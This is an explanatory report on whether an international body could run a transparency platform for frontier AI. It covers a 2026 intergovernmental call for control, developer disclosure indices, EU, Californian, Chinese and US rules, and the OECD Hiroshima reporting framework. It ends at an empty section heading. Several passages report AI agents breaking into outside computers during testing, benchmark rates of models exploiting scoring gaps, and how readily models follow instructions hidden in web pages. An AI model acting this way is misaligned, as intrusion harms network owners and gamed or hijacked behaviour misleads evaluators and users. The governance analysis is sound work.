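# Whether an international body could run a transparency platform for frontier AI

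## The question and the calls for an international body

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A developer is a company or public body that trains such models. There are few developers, and most are in the United States and China. UN News (2026), in its July summary of a report by a UN scientific panel, said that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent, and that companies from the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

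Other governments therefore have to protect their hospitals, banks and public records from systems that they did not build and know mainly from the developers' accounts. "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand," UN Secretary-General António Guterres said of the panel's report, according to the news outlet Rudaw. One possible remedy is a transparency platform, a shared system through which developers and states submit information about AI in a common format and others receive it under set rules of access. Whether an international body could run one depends partly on technical questions about what to report and how to check it. It also depends on states, because an international body has only the powers they give it.

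### From research to release

A developer's researchers first try out designs, data and training methods cheaply on small models. When a combination works, the company commits a lot of computing power to a full-size training run, which can last for weeks or months. The model first learns to predict text and other data, and further rounds of training then teach it to follow instructions, use software tools and finish long tasks. Staff test the model during and after training. They may also use it inside the company, for example to write code or run experiments, and this internal deployment often starts well before any customer sees the model. Finally, the company may release the model as a chat product, a paid interface for programmers or a download of its parameters, though some models are never released.

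Outsiders can learn much more about a frontier model once it is released. Anyone with an account can then probe it, and the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Before release, only the developer knows how much computing power went into training, what the danger tests found, what staff use the model for and whether anything has gone wrong, though employees and victims of a breach sometimes disclose information. A few government bodies also have some access. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models, but under voluntary agreements with the companies. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Program official, wrote in a July 2026 opinion piece that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work.

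The period before release matters more than it once did. In 2026 several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools) got into computers outside their developers' control, including an Australian government statistics portal. All of these incidents happened during testing, before the systems reached customers, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. If developers had been required to disclose only from release onward, the warning would have come too late to be useful.

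### Four things that people call transparency

Publication is the most familiar form of transparency. A developer makes a document public, such as a system card or a safety framework (its policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold). Researchers, journalists and rivals can then compare and criticize what different developers publish. But developers leave out whatever would help an attacker or a competitor, and readers cannot easily tell how much is missing.

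A confidential report to an authority can disclose more than a public one because only named recipients see it. Biometric Update describes a proposal from Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, who argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat environment before any offence or reportable incident occurs. He would have developers confidentially notify a regulator where serious cyber capability coincides with foreseeable exposure, and then assess and reduce the risk. The public would learn little from such a notice, and the regulator would need staff able to interpret it.

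Access for evaluators allows an independent evaluator, meaning an organisation outside the developer, to run its own tests on the model or inspect the company's practices rather than rely on the developer's report. How much it learns depends on how much access the developer gives it. An evaluator with an ordinary customer account cannot see what one testing the model with its safeguards switched off can.

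Governments also pass information to one another, and the developer may not be involved. An episode in June 2026 shows what other countries lack without this channel. The US government directed Anthropic, an American developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after concern about a reported way round their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including users abroad, for 18 days. Biometric Update noted that the episode left questions about the evidence behind the restriction and how anyone could review it.

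One of these practices can easily occur without the others. A company can publish hundreds of pages without giving any evaluator access, and a government can collect detailed confidential reports without sharing any of them. A promise of "more transparency" is vague unless the speaker specifies which practice they mean.

### Five questions for any platform

Anyone who designs a platform has to settle the following:

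1. Who reports? Developers are the obvious answer, but evaluators, states and a developer's own employees also hold relevant information. A designer must also decide which developers are large or capable enough to count.
2. What do they report? Candidates run from general policies to test results, internal deployments, serious incidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not).
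3. To whom? The recipient could be the public, a national regulator, an international secretariat, other governments, or different recipients for different items.
4. Under what confidentiality? The rules must cover who may read a report, who may pass it on, and when it becomes public.
5. Who checks it? Verification means that someone other than the reporter establishes whether a report is true and complete.

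The answer to any one of these questions limits the answers to the others. Suppose a model being tested in one country breaks into a hospital's server in another. If the developer publishes the details immediately, it may reveal a vulnerability that the hospital has not yet fixed. If it tells only its home regulator, the hospital's government learns nothing unless the regulator passes the report on. An international secretariat could alert both governments, but the developer would first want to know who else will read the report, and the secretariat would need a way to check for omissions. Strict confidentiality probably makes developers more candid, but it also reduces the number of people who could catch a false or incomplete report.

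### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The idea of an international body received its most prominent backing so far on 21 September 2026, when Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched a joint appeal at UN headquarters in New York. A few days earlier, in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced. He later compared the institution he had in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the broadcaster A News.

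The text is short. In the Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories make three requests, each to a different audience:

- They ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They should also see to it that countries in all regions have scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
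- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The text leaves most of the five design questions open. Companies would write protocols and governments would share incident reports, but the signatories do not say whether a developer must first report an incident to its government, which can share only what it knows. They define neither a serious incident nor a capability threshold, and they do not address confidentiality. Independent evaluators would do the checking under the first request, and the possible institution would do it under the third, where "enable verification" could range from sending inspectors to publishing a manual.

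The first request, which is addressed to companies, uses the word "mandatory". Companies can make a test compulsory under their own rules but cannot create a legal duty for their competitors. The request also uses the term "pre-deployment", which could mean before release or before a company's own staff start to use the model. If it means only before release, a developer could run a dangerous model in-house for months without having to test it.

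The third request bears most directly on a platform. An institution can convene states when a model crosses a threshold only if somebody tells it, and the developer will almost always be the first to know. The proposal therefore depends on a reporting system that its signatories have not described.

The signatories ask UN members to explore an institution, so the text itself creates no body with powers to compel disclosure worldwide. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the statement is not binding regulation and that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds and any global testing regime. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) described the statement as "just a call to action", though perhaps a promising sign of cooperation among middle powers. Støre's comparison with the IAEA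 thus describes an ambition. The IAEA, which dates from 1957, has a standing technical presence inside nuclear facilities because states accepted its safeguards by treaty.

Earlier, in September 2025, a group of scientists and public figures had asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, meaning uses and behaviours that no one should permit. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* reported that they wanted any agreement to include a list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body that the parties would appoint to oversee it. In that design, states bind themselves first and then create a body to oversee the agreement. The 2026 signatories were less firm, leaving open whether an institution would rest on a treaty.

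### Who signed, and who did not

The Finnish president's page of 21 September 2026 lists 22 signatories. One is Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission. The other 21 represent 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed.

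Press counts of the signatories vary. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions 21 countries and the Commission, but 21 is the number of national signatories on the Finnish page, not the number of countries. The statement stayed open for endorsement, and by 30 October *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026), which summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, put the total at more than 30 political leaders.

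Neither the United States nor China signed, and Stanciuc found that Britain, France, Japan and India were also not among the signatories on 22 September. This does not necessarily mean they oppose the declaration. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested that some governments would rather lead on their own text than sign someone else's, and noted that the British prime minister prefers to work through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. The absence of the United States and China is more serious for a platform, because nearly all the companies that would have to report are under the jurisdiction of one of those two governments. LaForge and Orr think the other countries still have leverage, because they could act together to limit access to their markets to companies that accept testing and audits. The September text contains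 no such condition.

Some critics think this route is too slow. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objected in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on. He wants the European Union and the US government to enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer intrusion. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD chief of staff pointed to two bodies that governments set up quickly: the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force against money laundering in 1989. These precedents are weaker than they first appear, because both bodies began as groups of willing states with the United States as a founding member.

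### Guterres's response and what has happened since

Guterres responded on the day of the launch with a post that welcomed the two leaders' initiative and repeated their request to UN members to explore an institution (reproduced in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported that he "urged" states to do so, which is slightly stronger than his wording. A Secretary-General can publicly support the proposal but cannot create an agency with powers over companies.

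Two days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council for something close to a transparency platform. According to ChannelNews, he proposed evaluation and verification that would let states see what frontier models can do and check each other's commitments. He also proposed a notification system for AI incidents that significantly affect global security. So at least one large developer favours international reporting in principle, though he left the difficult details, especially confidentiality, for others to settle.

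In November France launched the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which states and companies signed together, again without the US and Chinese governments. Guterres then went further than he had in September. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November he asked states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). But the call he announced at the close asked member states only "to begin discussions" on such a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He leaves office at the end of December, so any follow-up falls to his successor.

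That same week, UN members were divided even over a modestly worded draft resolution on AI governance. A General Assembly committee approved it on 25 November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The sponsors wanted to confirm the UN as a place where governments discuss civilian AI, and both the United States and the European Union objected. Von der Leyen had signed the September call, so support for exploring an institution evidently does not extend to every text on the UN's role in AI. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December.

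## What developers would have to disclose, and what they disclose now

The governments that signed the September call asked for shared reporting of serious incidents, but they did not list what else developers should report. Most of what a developer knows about a model would help nobody outside the company. An item belongs on a platform if reading it would change someone's decision, and it is much more useful if readers can compare it across developers. The table covers eight candidates, roughly in the order they arise.

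| Information | A decision it would inform | Who needs it | Does it exist in comparable form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs and computing power | When to book evaluators and prepare for a stronger model | Regulators, AI safety institutes | Rarely: few developers publish figures, and legal definitions differ |
| Training data | Whether to bring a copyright or privacy claim; how far to trust a test score | Rights holders, privacy regulators, evaluators | Partly: the EU has a template for a public summary |
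| Capability and safety test results | Whether to limit a release or fix exposed systems first | Regulators, other governments, operators of critical services | Partly for capabilities, rarely for dangers |
| Internal deployment | Whether in-house use needs limits before any release | The home regulator, governments whose networks are exposed | No: California receives confidential summaries |
| Share of AI research done by AI | How much time governments have to prepare for the next models | Regulators, AI safety institutes | No: there is no agreed measure |
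| Security of model weights | Whether thieves could get a model that the developer has not released | The home government, countries hosting data centres | No: only short public descriptions |
| Safeguards at release | Whether to buy or permit a product | Buyers, regulators | Descriptions often, evidence that they work rarely |
| Usage after release | Where to look for harm, and which services depend on one supplier | Governments, researchers | No |

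### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest measure of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers in the United States have compiled since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which companies build products, a category that includes frontier models and many weaker ones. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a question, such as how much computing power went into the final training run, and a company earns one point if its public information is enough to answer the question. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and consequences. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time.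 The companies could then correct or add to the draft, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

The final average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were in the middle group of seven companies, which averaged 36. The overall average probably overstates how open frontier developers are, because the three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and don't compete at the frontier.

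The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before falling. Some of the fall comes from changes in measurement. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several harder to satisfy, which is why Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advised caution in reading the decline. They also added four companies, including the two that scored lowest. Fewer companies cooperated as well. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary page, reports that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher because they can disclose new information in the process.

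Still, part of the decline looks real. Of the nine companies that appear in both editions, seven scored lower. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. A change of method cannot explain why AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld all three a year later.

Companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data (size, languages, subject matter and access), earning 15 per cent of the available points on average. The next lowest scores were for usage data (25 per cent), computing power (26), the impact of models after release (29), methods of acquiring data (31) and risks (32). Companies scored highest on safeguards for downstream users (75 per cent) and on release practices and acceptable-use policies (69 per cent each), and customers need much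 of this information to use the product.

The index is an incomplete guide for a platform because it covers only public disclosure. A company that scores zero for disclosing computing power may have given the figure to a regulator. The index also describes the flagship models of May 2025, before California's disclosure law took effect, and no newer edition has appeared to show whether the law changed what companies disclose.

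### Before and during training

Notice of a planned training run would give outsiders their earliest warning of a new model. A government that knew a much larger model was due in six months could reserve evaluators and computing time. It would still learn little about what the model will be able to do, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same hardware, so computing power is only a rough predictor.

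The computing power used to train a model is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single steps of arithmetic. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power their final training run took. Wan and colleagues found that the models with the highest outside estimates of computing power came from the developers who disclosed least about it.

Two developers may both report their training costs honestly but count different things. IBM said that its Granite model cost about $10 million, of which $4 million went on processing data, $2 million on trial runs to choose the settings, $2 million on the final run of the main training stage, and $2 million on later training and related experiments. The final run was therefore a fifth of the total. The company Writer put its cost at $7 million to $8 million, and Wan and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of that to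 the final run. If a platform asked both companies for "the cost of training" without defining it, their answers would not be comparable.

Authors want to know whether a company's training data includes their books, and privacy regulators want to know whether it includes customers' messages. Evaluators want to know whether it includes the questions used to test the model, because the model may have memorised the answers. None of the 13 companies disclosed how much their training data overlapped with test questions, so readers cannot be sure whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers.

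Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, lets anyone run the model but doesn't show what data it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full description of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. A Swiss public consortium has shown that such disclosure is possible by releasing the weights, data and training code of its national model, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). A safety platform may not need so much. For most decisions, a government would only need to know how far the training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate the model, and whether the developer removed material on weapons.

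### Test results

Twelve of the 13 companies published capability test results at release. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published those results with the model. Good capability scores help sell a product, while publishing a risk can expose the company to lawsuits.

The published results are also hard to compare. A model's score on a hacking test depends on which tools it had, how many attempts it got and whether its safeguards were on, and developers make these choices differently. Two of the 13 companies released enough code and instructions for outsiders to repeat the capability tests, and only IBM did so for the risk tests. A government that receives two system cards may be unable to tell which model is more dangerous.

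Outside testers can avoid the problem by putting every model through the same procedure. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, does this for 17 measures in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*, which relays a TechCrunch report, one measure is how often a model exploits a gap in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8 per cent of cases across 25 scenarios, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. But Gray Swan's figures cover models already on the market, and a regulator deciding on a release needs figures beforehand.

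Interest in comparable results extends beyond Western countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, recommends coordinating safety evaluations across countries to produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. The writing group assessed 24 countries from public information and found most better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. The report does not represent the position of the Chinese government or any company, so it is weak evidence of what either would accept.

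### Inside the company

The law has only begun to cover internal deployment. Most reporting duties start when a developer offers a model to others, and the index has no indicator for the dangers of using a model in-house. Yet the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing. A useful report would state which unreleased models staff are using, what permissions the models have, whether they can reach the internet and who can stop them. Other governments would not need most of this, but they would need to know if an unreleased model could break into networks on their territory.

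Knowing what share of AI research AI systems do would help governments judge how fast the next models will arrive. If a developer's models take over most of the work of designing their successors, progress could speed up while fewer people understand the details. The share is hard to measure because one company might count lines of code, another completed experiments, and a third staff hours saved. A company where AI writes nearly all the code but people still choose every experiment would report a very high share on the first measure and perhaps a low one on the second. No law discussed below requires developers to report such a figure. A platform would first need an agreed definition, and a trend within one company would probably be more reliable than a comparison between companies.

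The security of model weights also matters before release. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards, so foreign governments have reason to care how well developers guard them. Eight of the 13 companies described their protections publicly. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would secure their weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing on the subject. The index awards its point for a fairly general description, which Wan and colleagues think a company can give with little or no loss of security. Such a description would not be enough to judge whether a hostile intelligence service could steal the weights. An independent assessor could examine the defences and report only a grade on a common scale, so the platform would never hold the details.

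### At release and afterwards

Most developers can list their safeguards, but few show that they work. In the index, eight companies named the protections they added in the later stages of training, five linked those protections to particular risks, and three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published results on how well the protections worked. None gave outsiders the means to repeat the tests. Gray Swan found large differences when it gave models the same test of how well they resist instructions that attackers hide in material they read, such as a web page. The chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed was 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A hospital choosing a system to read incoming email would find these results more useful than a list of protections.

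Developers disclose even less about how their models are used after release. No company in the index published detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Anthropic went further than most by publishing an analysis of a million consumer conversations. Governments could use such data to see which tasks are moving to AI, where misuse is concentrated and whether several hospitals rely on the same supplier.

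Some of this information does not exist in any one place. IBM and Writer said that they learn little about how their business customers use the models. Developers of open-weight models know even less, because they cannot see how the models are used on other people's computers. Tech.eu reported that by late 2025 open-weight models made up roughly a third of usage on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. A platform would have to collect usage data for these models from cloud providers and large customers.

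### What the law already makes developers produce

**The European Union.** The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The system produces several documents, and they go to different readers:

- A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Above that line the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The notice can arrive before training ends, which makes it the nearest thing in current law to a warning of a planned run.
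- The Code's Model Documentation Form covers the model's design, data, computing power and energy use. The developer keeps the form on file and gives the relevant parts to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request. Companies that build on the model receive a shorter selection.
- A summary of the training content, on an AI Office template, is public.
- Developers of models with systemic risk who follow the Code send the AI Office their safety framework and a Safety and Security Model Report, which sets out the risks they examined, the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead.

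The Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU when necessary, if they have an agreement with those regulators that adequately protects it. An international secretariat is not a foreign regulator, so it would probably need a new legal basis or the developer's consent to receive it. Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the Code scored slightly higher on openness than those that did not, but this may only be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

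California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first US law of its kind, effective January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

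These large developers must publish a safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights and governs internal use. Before deploying a new model, a developer must also publish a transparency report, which for large developers includes the results of catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says that a system card with the same information satisfies this duty, and contrasts the public report with the EU's disclosures to regulators.

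California's *SB 53* treats internal deployment separately. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. Few other governments have a right to see this information, though California receives only the developer's own summary. The law allows state officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it names no foreign government or international body as a recipient of any report.

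Critics doubt that relying so heavily on disclosure is enough. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing AI, including accountability and data stewardship, and found that it aligned with them only partly or vaguely. It called the regime "foundational but limited".

**New York and Illinois.** New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After late amendments, it closely resembles SB 53, requiring developers to publish frameworks and send reports to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315. An international platform would have to deal with another set of officials and another confidentiality rule for each additional state law. American states do not conduct foreign policy, so sending their confidential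 reports abroad would probably require the federal government's cooperation.

**China.** Companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under the national standard for testing, a company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, including content that breaches "core socialist values", discrimination and privacy violations. The administration publishes the names of services that have completed the process but not their test results, and the rules create no channel for sending filings to foreign authorities. Another government would learn little from a pass under this standard about whether a model could help to attack a power grid. The generative AI rules also exempt models that a company develops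 or uses without offering them to the public in China.

The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to design a process for reviewing models before release. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, participating developers give the government access to qualifying models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. An earlier draft allowed 90 days.

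The United States is unlikely to share the results of these reviews widely. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to set the threshold for which models qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Foreign governments may therefore not know what level of capability triggers a review, and Washington could share classified scores only with governments it trusts with secrets. The order does create one channel for sharing information more widely, but it serves American infrastructure. It is a clearinghouse that helps AI companies and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks find and patch software flaws.

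The order builds on the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's earlier testing agreements. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* listed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, agencies cannot use the new framework to create a mandatory licence.

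The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed the one-page text with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of its models during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- assessments by an independent external auditor or evaluator;
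- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of them.

The audit reports go only to the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the text sets no common test method and establishes no government-appointed auditor. It also does not require companies to show audits to a regulator or another country. However, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If those meetings led to a shared audit format, a platform could adopt it. The federal position may also change soon. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reported that a new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities,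 so its report would be due in early February 2027.

### Could a developer report once and share with many?

Developers often complain about supplying the same facts on several forms. One remedy is a single report, completed by the developer, from which each authority takes what it needs. How well this would work depends on how much the forms overlap. The table compares California's transparency report with the EU's Model Documentation Form.

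| Field | California transparency report | EU Model Documentation Form |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Yes | Yes |
| Output types, such as text or images | Yes | Yes, and input types |
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Restrictions on use | Yes | Yes |
| Supported languages | Yes | No separate field |
| Catastrophic-risk results | Summary, for large developers | No: in the separate safety report |
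| Role of outside evaluators | Yes, for large developers | No: in the separate safety report |
| Architecture and size | No | Yes |
| Sources and selection of training data | No | Yes |
| Training compute and duration | No | Yes |
| Energy used in training | No | Yes |

The EU form and the California report have four fields in common, and these are the easiest to fill in. A developer normally puts a release date and a list of permitted uses on its website anyway, so sharing those fields would save it little work. The EU form has much more detail on how the company built the model, while the California report has more on the model's dangers.

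The overlap is larger if the comparison includes the EU's safety report, which, like California's, covers risk assessments, safeguards and outside evaluation. But the two define the risks differently. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident involving one of a few listed dangers could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The EU's Code has developers examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people. California's list doesn't include manipulation, and it covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, whereas the EU also covers help to human hackers. A developer could therefore write a complete summary for California that leaves out tests a European regulator would expect to see.

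The two laws also apply to different models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties but not to SB 53. The laws may also count a model's computing power differently, because the Commission's guidelines include computing power used to generate synthetic training data and California's definition does not mention it.

A common core with separate attachments looks more practical than a single form that satisfies everyone, which would have to follow the strictest definition of every term and which developers would probably resist. The core would identify the model, give its training compute under one agreed method, and list the tests the developer ran and the conditions it ran them under. An attachment for each jurisdiction would hold whatever its law adds. The EU form already labels each field to show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities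 or companies that build on the model, which suits this design.

Any platform can already copy California's public reports, but a shared format would not by itself give anyone permission to share confidential material. The rules described above mostly bind the officials who receive that material, and the developer can usually send the same file to someone else, subject to export controls and secrecy law. The quickest way to get confidential files to an international secretariat may therefore be for developers to send them directly rather than through a regulator.

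## How a public register of company reports works

Companies already send public reports on AI risk directly to an international organisation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy states, has collected them since February 2025 under the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. The framework is the closest thing to a working transparency platform for AI, but it is voluntary and accepts only public disclosures.

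*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces the framework to the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process at their summit in that city in May 2023, and in December their ministers adopted documents that included a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as identifying risks, reporting publicly and labelling AI-generated content. A company could endorse such a code and do nothing more. In March 2024 the ministers promised to develop a way of monitoring it with the OECD's help. The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer and launched it at a summit in Paris in February 2025.

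### One report's path to publication

To be eligible, a company must be based in a member country of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI (a related group of governments), or in a country that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is in none of these groups, so its developers appear to be excluded. Bogen and colleagues found that the rule also excludes companies from as many as 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

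The company then fills in the questionnaire. The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections:

- how the company identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages them and keeps its systems secure;
- what it publishes about its AI systems;
- how it governs itself and handles incidents;
- how it labels AI-generated content;
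- what safety research it pays for;
- what it does for wider human interests, such as education.

Each section heading lists the numbers of the code's actions that the section covers. Nearly all the answers are free text of any length. At the end, the company ticks a box to confirm that the information is accurate and truthful at the time of submission.

The OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, then follow the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* to confirm that the company is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers. The report goes online in full under the company's name, beside a notice that the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publication. In the same notice, the OECD tells companies to leave out anything confidential.

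In return, the OECD lists the company's name and logo on a web page, but stresses that the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. To stay listed, the company must complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months. The OECD may delist a company that misses this deadline or is found to have reported inaccurately or acted against its own report, though the company would lose little more than the listing. The Secretariat does not check the substance of reports, so someone else, perhaps a journalist, a customer or an employee, would have to catch any inaccuracy.

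### Two answers to one question

The OECD first asks companies how they define or classify "different types of risks related to AI, such as unreasonable risks". OpenAI and Anthropic both answered this question in April 2025.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a scorecard of capability levels. Models that score "High" on a dangerous capability "require safeguards that sufficiently minimize associated risks before they can be deployed", and models that score "Critical" need them before development can continue. OpenAI also says it ranks risks by likelihood and impact and pays particular attention to eight areas, from help with biological attacks to unequal performance across groups of users.

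Anthropic (2025) answered the same question in one sentence, which begins "Please see the 'Risk Identification' section of our Transparency Hub". The hub is part of Anthropic's own website.

A reader can learn almost nothing from these answers about which company classifies risks better. Anthropic's classification may be as thorough as OpenAI's, but the reader has to leave the register and check Anthropic's web page to find out, and Anthropic can change that page at any time. OpenAI's answer is fuller but does not explain how much risk counts as "sufficiently" minimised. Neither answer includes a test result.

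A later question in the same section has the opposite problem. The OECD asks whether the company uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks, and allows only a yes or no answer. OpenAI answered yes. Anyone can compare such answers across the register, but a company that reads one incident report a year could truthfully give the same answer as one with a full-time team reviewing them.

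The questionnaire also leaves out much of what governments would most like to know. The first version has no questions about planned training runs, computing power, internal deployment or the share of AI research done by AI. It covers the security of unreleased model weights, but a company can answer in general terms. The OECD asks whether a company publishes the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities elsewhere, but doesn't ask for the results themselves. OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside testers speaking 45 languages had probed GPT-4o before launch, which shows the scale of the effort but not what the testers got the model to do.

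### What researchers found in the first round

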